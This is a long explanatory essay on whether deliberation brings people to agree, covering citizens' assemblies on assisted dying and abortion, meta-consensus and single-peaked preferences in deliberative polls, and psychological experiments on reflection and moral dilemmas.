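The 92% in DemocracyNext's *End of Life Citizens' Assembly Concludes with 92% Consensus* is an even larger figure but a weaker measure of agreement on assisted dying, because it records members' approval of the final report. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Citizens' Convention in France 2022–2023* lists that approval separately from the 76% vote. The report sets out the cases for and against assisted dying, and Hoibian and colleagues quote the minority thanking the majority for giving them half of the speaking time and half of the space in the report. Members could approve the report because it described their disagreement fairly.

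The convention differed from the public more on the conditions for access than on the principle. In CRÉDOC's national surveys of 2014, 2017 and 2023, more than eight in ten people supported medically assisted suicide for very old people with an incurable illness. By 2023, support for allowing it for any adult who was conscious and free to choose, whatever their health, had risen to 56%, but only 22% of convention members supported access without conditions. On that point, the members were not simply following public opinion. Learning about the end of life may have made them more cautious, though the phrase "without conditions" may also have sounded more permissive than CRÉDOC's wording.

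A citizens' assembly is easier to judge if its organizers survey the public at the same time. As MPs prepared to debate assisted dying in September 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill second reading* (2026) presented the work of an English citizens' jury that had deliberated for eight weeks, along with two national surveys of 2,000 people each. Such surveys can show how a jury's conclusions differ from the views of people who haven't deliberated, but not whether the jurors' views converged.

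### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

People can support the same rule for different reasons. Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without settling the principles behind it. One example is the French convention's most popular conclusion, shared by 97% of members, that end-of-life care should improve. The members adopted 65 proposals for improving it, each with more than two-thirds support.

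Many opponents of assisted dying wanted better palliative care because they thought that adequate care for every patient might make a new law unnecessary. Supporters wanted better care too, but many also thought that people should be free to choose how they die, and that even good care leaves some suffering unrelieved. Both groups could therefore vote to train more nurses and open more palliative wards.

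Assembly members can vote the same way for different reasons, and their agreement may depend on a fact about medicine. Suppose one member supports assisted dying only because sedation doesn't always work, and another supports it out of respect for free choice. If doctors learned to relieve all pain at the end of life, the first member would no longer have a reason to support assisted dying, but the second would support it as much as before.

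People can also appeal to the same value and reach opposite conclusions. In the French report, supporters describe assisted dying as an act of fraternity and solidarity towards someone who is suffering. Opponents say that leaving each person to choose their own death goes against fraternity, and that vulnerable people might come to feel they are a burden. Part of this dispute is factual, since researchers could study whether such laws put pressure on vulnerable people, and the rest is about what fraternity requires. Recognising the other side's concern as legitimate is a form of meta-consensus, and people can do this while still voting against that side.

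In interviews for The Irish Times' *Why did Citizens' Assembly take liberal view on abortion?*, several Irish members explained their votes by saying they had realised that Irish women were already having abortions, many in England, so a ban at home did not prevent them. David Keogh, a lorry driver from Kildare, made this point but also asked why women should be treated as second-class citizens for making a choice about their own wellbeing. A member persuaded only by the first argument could have voted the same way as Keogh while still believing that abortion was wrong.

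## Checking whether people agree on what they disagree about

Nearly all members of the French convention approved its final report, though they remained divided on assisted dying. This kind of meta-consensus can grow without people's values moving any closer, so it is easy to mistake for convergence. It still matters for democracy because some forms of it make majority-vote results less arbitrary.

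### Agreement about values, beliefs and options

*Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) illustrates meta-consensus with a dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a road through World Heritage rainforest in far north Australia. Officially the road serves an isolated community, but tourists use it more.

They describe three groups. Preservationists put the environment first, believe the road harms it, and want the road closed. Pragmatists put the community's needs first, believe the road meets them, and want to keep it. Optimists also put the environment first, but they want to keep the road because they think tourism could make more people care about the rainforest. Optimists therefore share their main value with preservationists but agree with pragmatists on policy.

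Dryzek and Niemeyer doubt that such groups will often come to agree on values, beliefs or policies. They look instead for agreement about which values, beliefs and policies are worth considering.

| Type of meta-consensus | What people agree on | On the Bloomfield Track |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | Which values are legitimate | The environment and the community both matter, whichever comes first |
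| Epistemic | Which disputed beliefs are credible and relevant | It is reasonable to think that the road will open the rainforest to development |
| Preference | Which options are acceptable, and how to compare them | The real choice is between closing the road and keeping it in some form |

Normative meta-consensus is often easy to reach. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite psychological research which found that most people endorse the same basic values in the abstract and differ mainly in how they rank them. In the simple model of attitudes, this means that almost everyone gives every concern some weight. People still disagree about how much weight each concern should get, and normative meta-consensus does not resolve that disagreement.

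People find it harder to agree on what they disagree about when each side's identity depends on rejecting the other's. In Colorado, a mediator brought together 60 to 70 people, including gay activists, people with AIDS and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights, to advise the state on preventing HIV. The activists wanted to treat AIDS as a matter of public health, and the Christians thought it was entirely a moral issue. After months of meetings, they agreed that prevention methods should suit communities with different moral views. They recommended moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay people, though each side still objected to one of these.

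Nobody's values seem to have changed. After the group reached its agreement, its members argued about whether being gay was a lifestyle choice, and the mediator suggested that everyone go home when the argument seemed likely to get out of control.

Any meta-consensus also excludes some positions. Dryzek and Niemeyer would not defend one that accepted Nazi values, and they would exclude scientific claims that rest only on research by interested parties. They point out that even Mouffe's distinction between adversaries and enemies requires some agreement about which positions are legitimate. But people who disagree about values will often disagree about which values to exclude.

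### When majorities go in a circle

Preference meta-consensus matters because of a problem that Condorcet discovered. Three people rank three options:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A > B > C | A > B > C |
| Person 2 | B > C > A | B > C > A |
| Person 3 | C > A > B | C > B > A |

Before the change, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each option loses to another, so there is no majority winner, and the outcome depends on the order of the votes. If the chair puts A against B and then the winner against C, C wins. If the first vote is B against C, A wins, and if it is A against C, B wins. The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1982 that results like these make it meaningless to speak of the will of the people.

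In the second column, Person 3 has swapped A and B. B now beats both A and C by two to one, so it wins whatever the order of the votes. Each person still has a different favourite, so they agree no more than before about which option is best.

All three rankings now fit the line A–B–C. They are single-peaked, meaning that each person likes an option less the further it lies from his or her favourite in either direction. Person 3's old ranking didn't fit because it put B last, although B lies between C and A.

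In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that single-peaked rankings always produce a majority winner. If an odd number of people are arranged along the line by their favourites, the middle person's favourite beats every other option. Against an option to its left, it gets the votes of the middle person and everyone to the right, who together are more than half. The same reasoning applies to options on its right.

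The rankings in a real group rarely all fit one line, so researchers score the group by the largest share of people whose rankings do. In the example, the score rises from 2/3 to 1. Such a rise is the most common form of preference structuration, and a circle becomes less likely as the score rises.

The score can't fall to zero, so it is easy to misread. With three options, a ranking fails to fit a line only if it puts the middle option last. The option that the fewest people rank last can serve as the middle, and at most a third of people can rank it last. So the lowest possible score for three options is 2/3, unless people rank some options as equal. The minimum is 1/3 for four options and 2/15 for five.

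### How people with different values can share a line

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) suggests how discussion could lead people to arrange options along the same line. People comparing sources of electricity may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is cleaner still but costs the most. They can then place the options in that order and choose a point on the line according to how much they care about cost and the environment.

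In the simple model, suppose everyone agrees that coal scores 10 for low cost and 0 for the environment, gas scores 7 and 6, and wind scores 0 and 10.

| Weights (cost, environment) | Coal | Gas | Wind | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 2.0 | Coal > gas > wind |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 4.0 | Gas > coal > wind |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 8.0 | Wind > gas > coal |

These three people agree on the facts and weigh their values very differently, yet their rankings fit one line and gas wins. Their different weights spread them out along that line. Information about the options could have produced this structure without changing anyone's weights.

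The result also depends on the options. If gas scored only 3 on both counts, the second person would rank it last, and the three rankings would no longer fit a common line. Adding a third concern, such as jobs, could have the same effect.

### Nine deliberative polls

List and colleagues tested whether deliberation brings people's rankings closer to fitting a common line, using nine deliberative polls in which people ranked options on 13 issues. Six Texas electricity companies each commissioned one of the polls to ask how to meet demand for power. Three of these polls also asked people to rank broader goals, such as low cost and environmental quality. The other three polls covered the British monarchy, the 1999 referendum on an Australian republic, and airport and tax-sharing questions in New Haven.

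The researchers expected a larger effect on low-salience issues, which had received little public attention, and among people who deliberated more effectively. They judged effectiveness by how many factual questions people answered correctly at the end, and had enough questions to do this for ten of the 13 issues.

| | Mean score before | Mean score after | Change, more knowledgeable | Change, less knowledgeable |
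|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low salience: Texas electricity policies, tax sharing (7 issues) | 0.486 | 0.627 | +0.209 | +0.133 |
| Moderate salience: Texas electricity goals (3 issues) | 0.308 | 0.424 | +0.130 | +0.103 |
| High salience: monarchy, republic, airport (3 issues) | 0.751 | 0.745 | +0.081 | −0.106 |

The average increase over all 13 issues was 0.101. By a rough test, the increases on nine of the ten issues of low or moderate salience were larger than chance would explain. The largest increase was on tax sharing in New Haven, where the score rose from 0.515 to 0.803. The options on that issue had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

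On all ten issues with enough factual questions, the more knowledgeable participants ended up closer to a common line. Careful people's tendency to give tidier rankings doesn't fully explain this, because on tax sharing both groups started at about 0.52, but the more knowledgeable reached 0.87 and the less knowledgeable only 0.71.

The difference between high- and low-salience issues is harder to interpret. List and colleagues think that rankings on well-known issues had less room to improve because people had already discussed them. But those rankings had plenty of room to improve, and most of it remained after the weekend. All three issues had three options, so their scores could hardly have been much lower than 2/3. By our calculation from the individual polls, the high-salience issues started about 27% of the way from their minimum score to 1, and the low-salience ones about 23%. On the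 monarchy, the score was at its minimum both before and after the weekend.

### Whether the rankings only looked more orderly because people agreed more

If everyone came to rank the options identically, their rankings would automatically fit a common line. To rule this out, List and colleagues measured the probability that two people picked at random, with replacement, had the same favourite option. This probability rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell by 0.046 on average.

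In the poll for CPL, one of the Texas companies, 68% of people with a clear favourite initially wanted new wind or solar plants. Afterwards, 47% preferred conservation, 30% fossil fuels and 16% wind or solar. Agreement on favourites fell from 0.494 to 0.336, while the score for fitting a common line rose from 0.389 to 0.519. The researchers comment that the more people came to disagree, the more they agreed about what they were disagreeing about. But the correlation supporting this across the 13 issues is only −0.31, which could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that growing agreement does not explain the rise in structure.

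The score could also have risen because people made up their minds rather than because they came to see the options in the same order. By List and colleagues' definition, a ranking is single-peaked only if it has a single favourite. Before the CPL poll, 70 of the 216 participants had no single favourite, perhaps because they ranked options as equal, and afterwards only 10 had none. In four of the six Texas polls on electricity policy, the number of people with a favourite grew by more than the number whose rankings fitted the common line.

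New Haven provides better evidence. On tax sharing, only ten more people had a favourite after the weekend, but 38 more had rankings that fitted the common line. People's score for tax sharing rose largely or entirely while they were discussing it, whichever subject they discussed first. This timing makes it unlikely that answering the questionnaire a second time caused the rise.

### Comparing reasons with conclusions

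A common line doesn't show whether people's preferences follow from their reasons. Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) tried to measure this in *The Ends of Deliberation*, using a 12-person citizens' jury that spent four days in 2000 considering what to do about the Bloomfield Track. The jurors ranked five options: surfacing the road with bitumen, upgrading it with gravel, stabilizing the steep slopes, leaving it alone, or closing it.

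Before deliberating, no more than four jurors favoured any one option. Afterwards, seven of the twelve wanted to close the road, three wanted to leave it alone and two wanted to stabilize the slopes. The number whose rankings fitted a scale from most to least access rose only from nine to ten. Niemeyer and Dryzek think preference meta-consensus developed instead as the jurors came to see the choice as one between closing the road and all the other options.

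The researchers used a method called Q sorting to record the jurors' reasons. Each juror placed 42 statements about the road on a nine-point scale from "most agree" to "most disagree". A quota limited how many statements could go at each point, so jurors had to decide which mattered most to them. The statements covered values and factual beliefs.

The researchers then compared the jurors in pairs. For each of the 66 pairs, they calculated two correlations, one between the two jurors' sorts of the statements and one between their rankings of the options. If preferences follow from reasons, the more similarly two jurors sort the statements, the more similarly they should rank the options. The correlation between these two kinds of agreement was −0.12 before the jury met and 0.75 afterwards. Niemeyer and Dryzek call this relationship intersubjective consistency.

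They attribute the improvement to jurors giving up two claims that campaigners had used to stir up feeling. The first was that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs. Average agreement with this claim fell from 1.40 to −0.80 on a scale from −4 to 4. The second was that the road gave important quick access to remote areas. Average agreement with it fell from 0.50 to −0.67. Jurors learned that there was another route inland and became more worried that the road would bring development.

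Niemeyer and Dryzek found that the jurors' basic commitments to the environment and to fair access hardly changed. But the average correlation between two jurors' rankings of the options rose from 0.13 to 0.72, while the correlation between their sorts of the statements rose only from 0.45 to 0.52. Policy attitudes converged strongly, and changes in factual belief seem to account for much of it.

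Twelve people are too few to support a general conclusion, and there was no control group. The 66 pairs are also not independent, since one juror who changes his mind affects 11 of them.

Even with a larger group, consistency would not measure convergence. Two hostile camps, each with its own reasons and its own policy, would score very well. Niemeyer and Dryzek acknowledge that a group that agreed about everything could score badly, because there would be no differences to correlate. The score also falls when people support the same policy for different reasons, which many people would count as a success. Both sides of the French convention did this when they voted for better palliative care.

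The two researchers later worked with Francesco Veri and André Bächtiger to develop the same comparison into the Deliberative Reason Index. The index also measures how closely agreement on considerations matches agreement on options, so it can rise even if people still disagree about both.

### Whether meta-agreement asks too much

The philosophers Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that agreeing on how to see a dispute can be harder than agreeing on what to do. They identify three steps in the usual account of how deliberation produces single-peaked rankings. People agree on a consideration for comparing the options, agree on where each option falls on that scale, and then each rank the options by distance from their own favourite. For example, people might compare a ban on religious schools, permission for private ones and public funding by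 how widely each would make religious education available.

Ottonelli and Porello object that agreeing on a consideration usually means agreeing on a pair of opposed values. If everyone compared policies by fairness alone and agreed on which were fairest, they would all rank them the same way. For people to disagree along one line, some must argue for another value, such as productivity, and everyone must accept that more fairness means less productivity. Ottonelli and Porello think this turns mere difference into confrontation.

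Placing the options on a line requires people to agree on the facts and on what the words mean, but these are often what they disagree about. A conservative, a libertarian and a feminist may all appeal to gender equality but disagree about whether compulsory maternity leave promotes it. If someone's ranking doesn't fit the line, the account implies that she is irrational, when she may have meant something different by "equality".

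People can agree on a policy without agreeing on what they disagree about. For example, feminists who support legal abortion might join its opponents in backing a ban on one practice because the feminists consider it unsafe.

The objection about confrontation seems overstated. In the electricity example, people only have to recognise that the cheaper of these three options are less clean, not that cheapness and cleanliness are opposed in principle. The requirement to agree on facts is a more serious problem, because the line disappears if people's beliefs about gas differ enough. The Colorado participants never agreed on a common dimension. They accepted that each other's values deserved consideration in public policy, which is a much weaker kind of meta-consensus and easier to reconcile with pluralism.

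Ottonelli and Porello accept that deliberation may produce single-peaked rankings in some other way, so their argument doesn't contradict the poll results. List and colleagues describe one such way. People may copy their rankings from politicians they trust, and if the politicians' rankings fit a line, the copied rankings will too. The larger gains among more knowledgeable participants suggest that copying is not the whole explanation.

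Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated the process on a computer. They allowed people to be indifferent between options, as many of the Texans may have been. A person's preferences can then have a plateau, a stretch of the line on which several options tie for first place. In the simulations, rational deliberation tended to bring preferences closer to this single-plateaued pattern, which allows a group to reach a coherent ranking even when some members are indifferent. But when the simulated people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences. Both results held whether or not the participants reached a meta-agreement.

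Simulations can show that stubbornness could cause this, but not how often it does. Something similar may have happened on the three high-salience issues, where the less knowledgeable participants' rankings became less orderly. On the republic and the airport, the common line changed during the weekend, and List and colleagues found that many of these participants' rankings still fitted the old one.

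### What a common line leaves undecided

When rankings fit a common line, nobody can alter the majority winner by reordering the votes or gain by misreporting a preference. The benefit depends on how often majority preferences would otherwise form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Several studies that List and colleagues cite suggest that such cycles are rare.

A campaign can also produce a common line, so a high score is not evidence that people have thought an issue through. Before deliberation, the Australian republic had the highest score of the 13 issues, at 0.828. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that politicians had created much of this order. Monarchists and supporters of a directly elected president had jointly attacked the proposal for a president chosen by parliament as a "politician's republic". After the weekend, the score was slightly lower, at 0.776, but the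 number of participants whose first choice was the parliamentary model had risen from 69 to 209.

The majority winner also depends on who takes part. The Irish assembly's questions about abortion ran roughly from strict to permissive, so members' preferences may well have fitted a common line, which would have kept the majority's preferences from forming a circle. But the assembly was still unrepresentative because few opponents of change joined, which would have moved its middle member towards the permissive end.

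Rankings also don't show how much people mind losing. Someone might rank a law allowing abortion only to save the woman's life first, one allowing it up to 12 weeks second, and one with no limit last. That ranking fits the line perfectly. If the 12-week law wins, a neutral observer may call it a compromise, but the person who ranked it second may still believe that it permits killing.

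## Testing whether reflection moves moral judgments in one direction

The voters in Dallas and the jurors who considered the Bloomfield Track judged real policies, so their answers depended partly on what they expected those policies to do. Psychologists can reduce the influence of such expectations by inventing moral dilemmas with fixed outcomes. Everyone who accepts the story has the same facts, so any disagreement is mainly about what matters. Researchers have used these dilemmas to test whether thinking harder moves people towards the same kind of answer.

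### Greene's dual-process theory

In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can save several people by causing the death of one. The best-known examples involve a runaway trolley heading for five workmen. In the switch dilemma, you can hit a switch that diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one workman instead. In the footbridge dilemma, you can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of hitting the switch but not of pushing the stranger, though either would save five people and kill one.

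The American psychologist Joshua Greene explains the difference with a dual-process theory, which he and his colleagues proposed in 2001. In this theory, automatic, often emotional reactions tend to produce deontological judgments, which rule out some ways of treating people even when the results would be good. Slower, deliberate reasoning tends to produce utilitarian judgments, which favour the best total outcome. The thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a strong automatic reaction that few people override, while the thought of hitting a switch provokes a weak one.

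If the theory is right, people who disagree because some of them follow their first reaction might agree after more thought. In *Moral Tribes* (2013), Greene argued that groups with conflicting moral intuitions could settle their disputes by comparing how each option would affect everyone's happiness. But De Neys warns in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (2020) that an answer isn't correct just because someone reached it by deliberating, so evidence that reflection makes people more willing to push the stranger would not show that they ought to push him.

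Researchers can measure how reflective people are and compare this with their moral judgments. This can't show that reflection caused any difference, because reflective and unreflective people may differ in other ways. Experiments can show this if they change how much people reflect. Researchers can try to make people reflect, or try to stop them by setting a time limit or giving them something else to do, such as memorising digits.

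### Making people think more or less

The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, consists of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, used the test to put people in a reflective frame of mind. They randomly assigned 92 people to solve the puzzles either before or after judging three dilemmas. One was a version of the footbridge dilemma, and in another a mother must smother her crying baby to keep soldiers from finding the people hiding with her. People who solved the puzzles first rated the sacrifices as more acceptable, averaging 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with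 3.25 for the others. The difference was only just statistically significant.

*Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* (Pereira, 2024) summarises later attempts to repeat the experiment, which mostly failed. In a 2017 study of about 300 people, the average rating was 3.19 with the puzzles first and 2.99 with the puzzles last, a difference that chance could easily explain. In a 2019 study, people who solved the puzzles first approved slightly less. Greene and two colleagues reproduced the effect in 2014, but with only 17 participants. The puzzles may have stopped prompting reflection, since most participants in the 2019 study had seen them before.

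In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) tried to prevent reflection instead. They gave four dilemmas to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had at most 35 seconds to answer each one, and the others had to wait 35 seconds before answering. Those who had to wait approved of slightly fewer sacrifices (45.3% compared with 48.6%), whereas Greene's theory predicts they would approve of more, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a separate experiment with 311 Swedish students, approval was 46.0% under a demanding mental task and 50.7% without one. This difference is in the direction Greene's theory predicts, but it could also be due to chance.

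One weakness of the timed experiment is that 35 seconds may be enough time to reason about a short story. The researchers checked that time pressure makes people answer more intuitively, but in another session, with a different task and a 7-second limit.

*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren 2024) combined 68 studies that tried to encourage or prevent reflection, with 14,003 participants. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations in the direction Greene predicts, just short of statistical significance. If people were evenly split on a dilemma, an effect of that size would move roughly two in every hundred towards the sacrifice. Even this estimate may be too high, because small studies that contradicted the theory seem to have gone unpublished. When Rehren used a standard method to correct for the missing studies, the estimate fell to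 −0.02.

A small effect is still possible. In studies that included a check that their method worked, the average effect was 0.11 and statistically significant. Results also varied far more than chance would explain, even within single studies, so an average near zero may hide effects that differ from one dilemma to another.

Wim De Neys and Bence Bago tested a different part of the theory, the idea that people reach utilitarian answers by correcting a deontological first reaction. In the four studies reported in *The intuitive greater good* (2019), people gave a first answer under time pressure while doing a memory task, then gave a second answer with no time limit. In more than 70% of the cases where people ended up approving of the sacrifice, they had already approved of it in their first answer, so they had no deontological answer to correct. Białek and De Neys (2017) concluded in *Dual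 processes and moral conflict* that people who reject a sacrifice also intuitively grasp the case for it.

A more recent experiment by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski found a shift in the opposite direction. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. Thinking about reasons may help people remember a rule as well as count lives, so it need not favour either kind of answer.

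### When moving the same way increases disagreement

Even if reflection pushed everyone in one direction, people would not necessarily agree more. If a share *p* of a group approves of a sacrifice, the chance that two people picked at random will disagree is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*). This chance is highest when the group is evenly split. The table applies the formula to the timed experiment by Tinghög and colleagues. In the fumes dilemma, a watchman can divert poisonous fumes from three patients to one. In the lifeboat dilemma, someone can throw an injured passenger overboard to keep the boat afloat.

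| | Approve, under time pressure | Approve, after waiting | Chance that two people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% | 45% → 48% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% | 38% → 26% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% | 48% → 49% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% | 50% → 50% |

In both trolley dilemmas, people who had to wait were less willing to sacrifice one person, and both differences were statistically significant. This brought people closer to agreement about the footbridge, where most already opposed the sacrifice, but left them slightly more divided about the switch, where most approved of it. If reflection had instead increased approval, as Greene predicts, people would have become more divided about the footbridge, at least until half of them approved.

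Average ratings raise the same problem. The half-point difference that Paxton and colleagues found could have come from everyone rating the sacrifices half a point higher (parallel updating) or from a few people changing their minds completely.

### What reflective people approve of

Many researchers have found that people who do well on reasoning tests are more likely to approve of sacrificing one person to save several. People may approve either because they care about the number of lives saved or because they are less bothered by harming someone, which makes the finding harder to interpret.

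Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted a method called process dissociation in 2013 to separate these two motives. It adds dilemmas in which the harm brings too little benefit for either motive to favour it. For example, a person might judge animal experiments that could lead to a life-saving drug, and then the same experiments for a cosmetic that keeps skin smooth. Researchers calculate two scores for each person:

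U = share of harms rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large

D = share rejected when the benefit is large ÷ (1 − U)

U measures how much a person responds to the size of the benefit, and D measures how strongly they reject harm apart from that.

| | Rejects harm for a small benefit | Rejects harm for a large benefit | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.86 |
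| Person 2 | 60% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Person 1 and Person 2 respond equally to the benefit, but Person 2 is less opposed to harm. Person 2 therefore approves of 70% of the sacrifices with a large benefit, while Person 1 approves of only 40%, which makes Person 2 look much more utilitarian.

Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, compared people's reasoning with their moral judgments in eight studies with listed samples totaling 3,411 people. The first two, which used only ordinary dilemmas, were inconclusive. Five others, with 2,125 people, used process dissociation to measure concern for outcomes (U) separately from concern about causing harm (D). People who reasoned better or enjoyed thinking more tended to have higher U scores, but neither trait was clearly linked to D. Reflective people therefore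 seem to give more weight to outcomes without caring less about harm.

The link between reflection and moral judgment depends on how researchers measure reflection. Two studies in *Not All Who Ponder Count Costs* (Byrd and Conway, 2019) found that people who did well on arithmetic puzzles, such as the bat-and-ball problem, had stronger utilitarian tendencies. People who did well on logic problems had stronger utilitarian and stronger deontological tendencies. Someone with stronger tendencies of both kinds may feel the dilemma more keenly without being more likely to approve of the sacrifice.

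People who are comfortable with numbers may be more willing to judge an act by how many lives it saves. Spears and colleagues (2021) found that giving people feedback on a numeracy test made them more utilitarian, while feedback on the Cognitive Reflection Test had little effect. In *Why does the Cognitive Reflection Test (sometimes) predict utilitarian moral judgment*, Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015) found that puzzles without a tempting wrong answer predict utilitarian judgments as well as puzzles with one. That is hard to explain if the test predicts these judgments because it measures people's ability to resist a first reaction.

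Most of these studies ask whether a sacrifice is acceptable, but utilitarians usually hold that it is required. In *Are thoughtful people more utilitarian?*, Royzman, Landy and Leeman (2015) asked about both. According to *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant* (Gouiran and Cova, 2024), people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to find the sacrifice permissible but optional, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.29 in the two studies. They were no more likely to think it required.

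Royzman and his co-authors think that reflective people hesitate to condemn either choice in a dilemma because they notice more of the considerations on each side. Gouiran and Cova suggest that reflective people are also more lenient in general. In two studies, with 455 and 428 participants, they found that reflective people judged even minor, clear-cut wrongs less harshly, and that this leniency partly explained their answers to the dilemmas.

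If so, reflection may produce something closer to normative meta-consensus than to convergence on an answer. Two people who accept that the trolley driver is permitted either to hit the switch or to leave it alone have less to disagree about, even if they would act differently.

### Sacrificing one person and caring about everyone

The philosopher Guy Kahane and his colleagues object that sacrificial dilemmas capture only part of utilitarianism. In 2018 they published a questionnaire that measures willingness to harm some people for a greater good separately from impartial concern for everyone's welfare. The items on impartial concern include the view that people should not keep money they don't need if it could do a lot of good elsewhere. Someone can hold that view and still refuse to push the stranger, and someone who would push him may not care much about people far away.

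Reflection may affect people's impartial concern for others differently from their willingness to accept harm for a greater good. In 2019, Valerio Capraro, Jim Everett and Brian Earp reported three experiments in which they encouraged 970 people to rely on either intuition or reason. Those encouraged to rely on intuition were less willing to accept such harm, but no less committed to impartial concern. Reflective people may also be less demanding about helping others. Gouiran and Cova describe studies in which people who scored higher on reasoning tests were less likely to condemn someone for keeping a fortune that could have helped others.

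Reflective people seem more willing to permit a sacrifice that utilitarians would require, but also more willing to excuse people who give less than utilitarians think they should. It is therefore misleading to say that reflection makes people "more utilitarian".

### Whether arguments change moral judgments

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people mostly reach moral judgments by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. He and his colleagues had told students about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm. Many students condemned the pair and mentioned dangers that the story had ruled out. When an interviewer pointed this out, some admitted that they couldn't explain their judgment but kept it, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

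Edward Royzman and other critics replied that many people don't believe the story. Someone who thinks that sex between siblings would probably harm them has a reason to condemn it, even if the experimenter says it wouldn't. People may also doubt that one man's body would stop the trolley in the footbridge dilemma. Dilemmas therefore don't completely remove disagreements about facts.

People may disagree about whether a question is a moral one. *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (Royzman, Landy and Goodwin, 2014) reports two American studies that found a link between reflection and which unconventional acts people regard as moral matters. According to Gouiran and Cova, people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were less likely to condemn harmless violations.

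Paxton and colleagues also used the sibling story to test whether good arguments can change such judgments. They gave people either a strong or a weak argument in the couple's defence. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only when people had extra time to deliberate. This is some evidence against the idea that people reason only to defend what they already feel. But both arguments defended the couple, so the experiment doesn't show what people would think after hearing both sides.

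In 2018, Matthew Stanley and colleagues gave people reasons for the option they had chosen in a dilemma, reasons against it, or both. People who saw only opposing reasons were more likely to change their decisions than those who saw only supporting ones, but the effects were small, and most people kept their original decision. Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice as better. This resembles the biased assimilation that Lord, Ross and Lepper observed in their death penalty study. Short lists of reasons may be a weak test, since participants had probably thought of some of them already.

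In a 2015 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other academics trolley dilemmas in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgments at least as much as the other academics'. It still mattered when participants had to wait and consider other versions of the case, and when they reported expertise on the subject. Years of philosophical training evidently don't guarantee that people's judgments depend only on the reasons they have considered.

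Philosophers also disagree about the underlying moral theory. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them in 2020, about a third leaned towards consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism), a third towards deontology and a third towards virtue ethics, which focuses on character. Philosophers may have chosen the profession partly because they already held unusual views, so we can't tell from the survey how training affected their views. But the results give little support to the idea that long and careful reflection leads to a single moral theory.

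Sustained teaching can change students' views on a particular question. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article on their subject, could watch a related video, and discussed it for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

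The researchers, who published their results in 2020, also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating it, and stayed at 52% among the others. So the teaching seems to have changed some students' behavior as well as their stated views, though it isn't clear whether the article, the video or the discussion was responsible.

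The same students probably disagreed more after the class. The chance that two of them would differ was 41% in the charity group and 49% in the meat group, using the formula for the dilemmas and counting each student as either agreeing or not. When an argument persuades people to adopt a minority view, disagreement rises until half of them hold it, and only then falls. Some of the change may have come from learning how factory farms treat animals, which would be a change in factual beliefs rather than in values.

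### Discussing dilemmas in small groups

Joaquin Navajas and colleagues studied how groups of three settle moral disagreements, using crowds at live events in two countries. Their 2019 paper covers 3,288 people in one study and 582 in another. Participants first judged controversial actions on their own and stated how confident they were. The groups then tried to agree on a rating.

Groups were more likely to succeed when the members with extreme views were unsure of them and another member held a moderate view confidently. These confident moderates, called "confident grays", had the most influence on the group's rating and seem to have acted as mediators. But a rating in the middle of the scale may be a compromise that nobody in the group fully believes.

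Groups can also move beyond the average of their members' views. In 2022, Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami reported two experiments in which people judged moral dilemmas privately, then jointly after discussion in groups of four or five, and then privately again. The joint judgments were more utilitarian than the private ones. In the first experiment, the difference largely disappeared when people answered alone again, so discussion doesn't seem to have changed their values for long.

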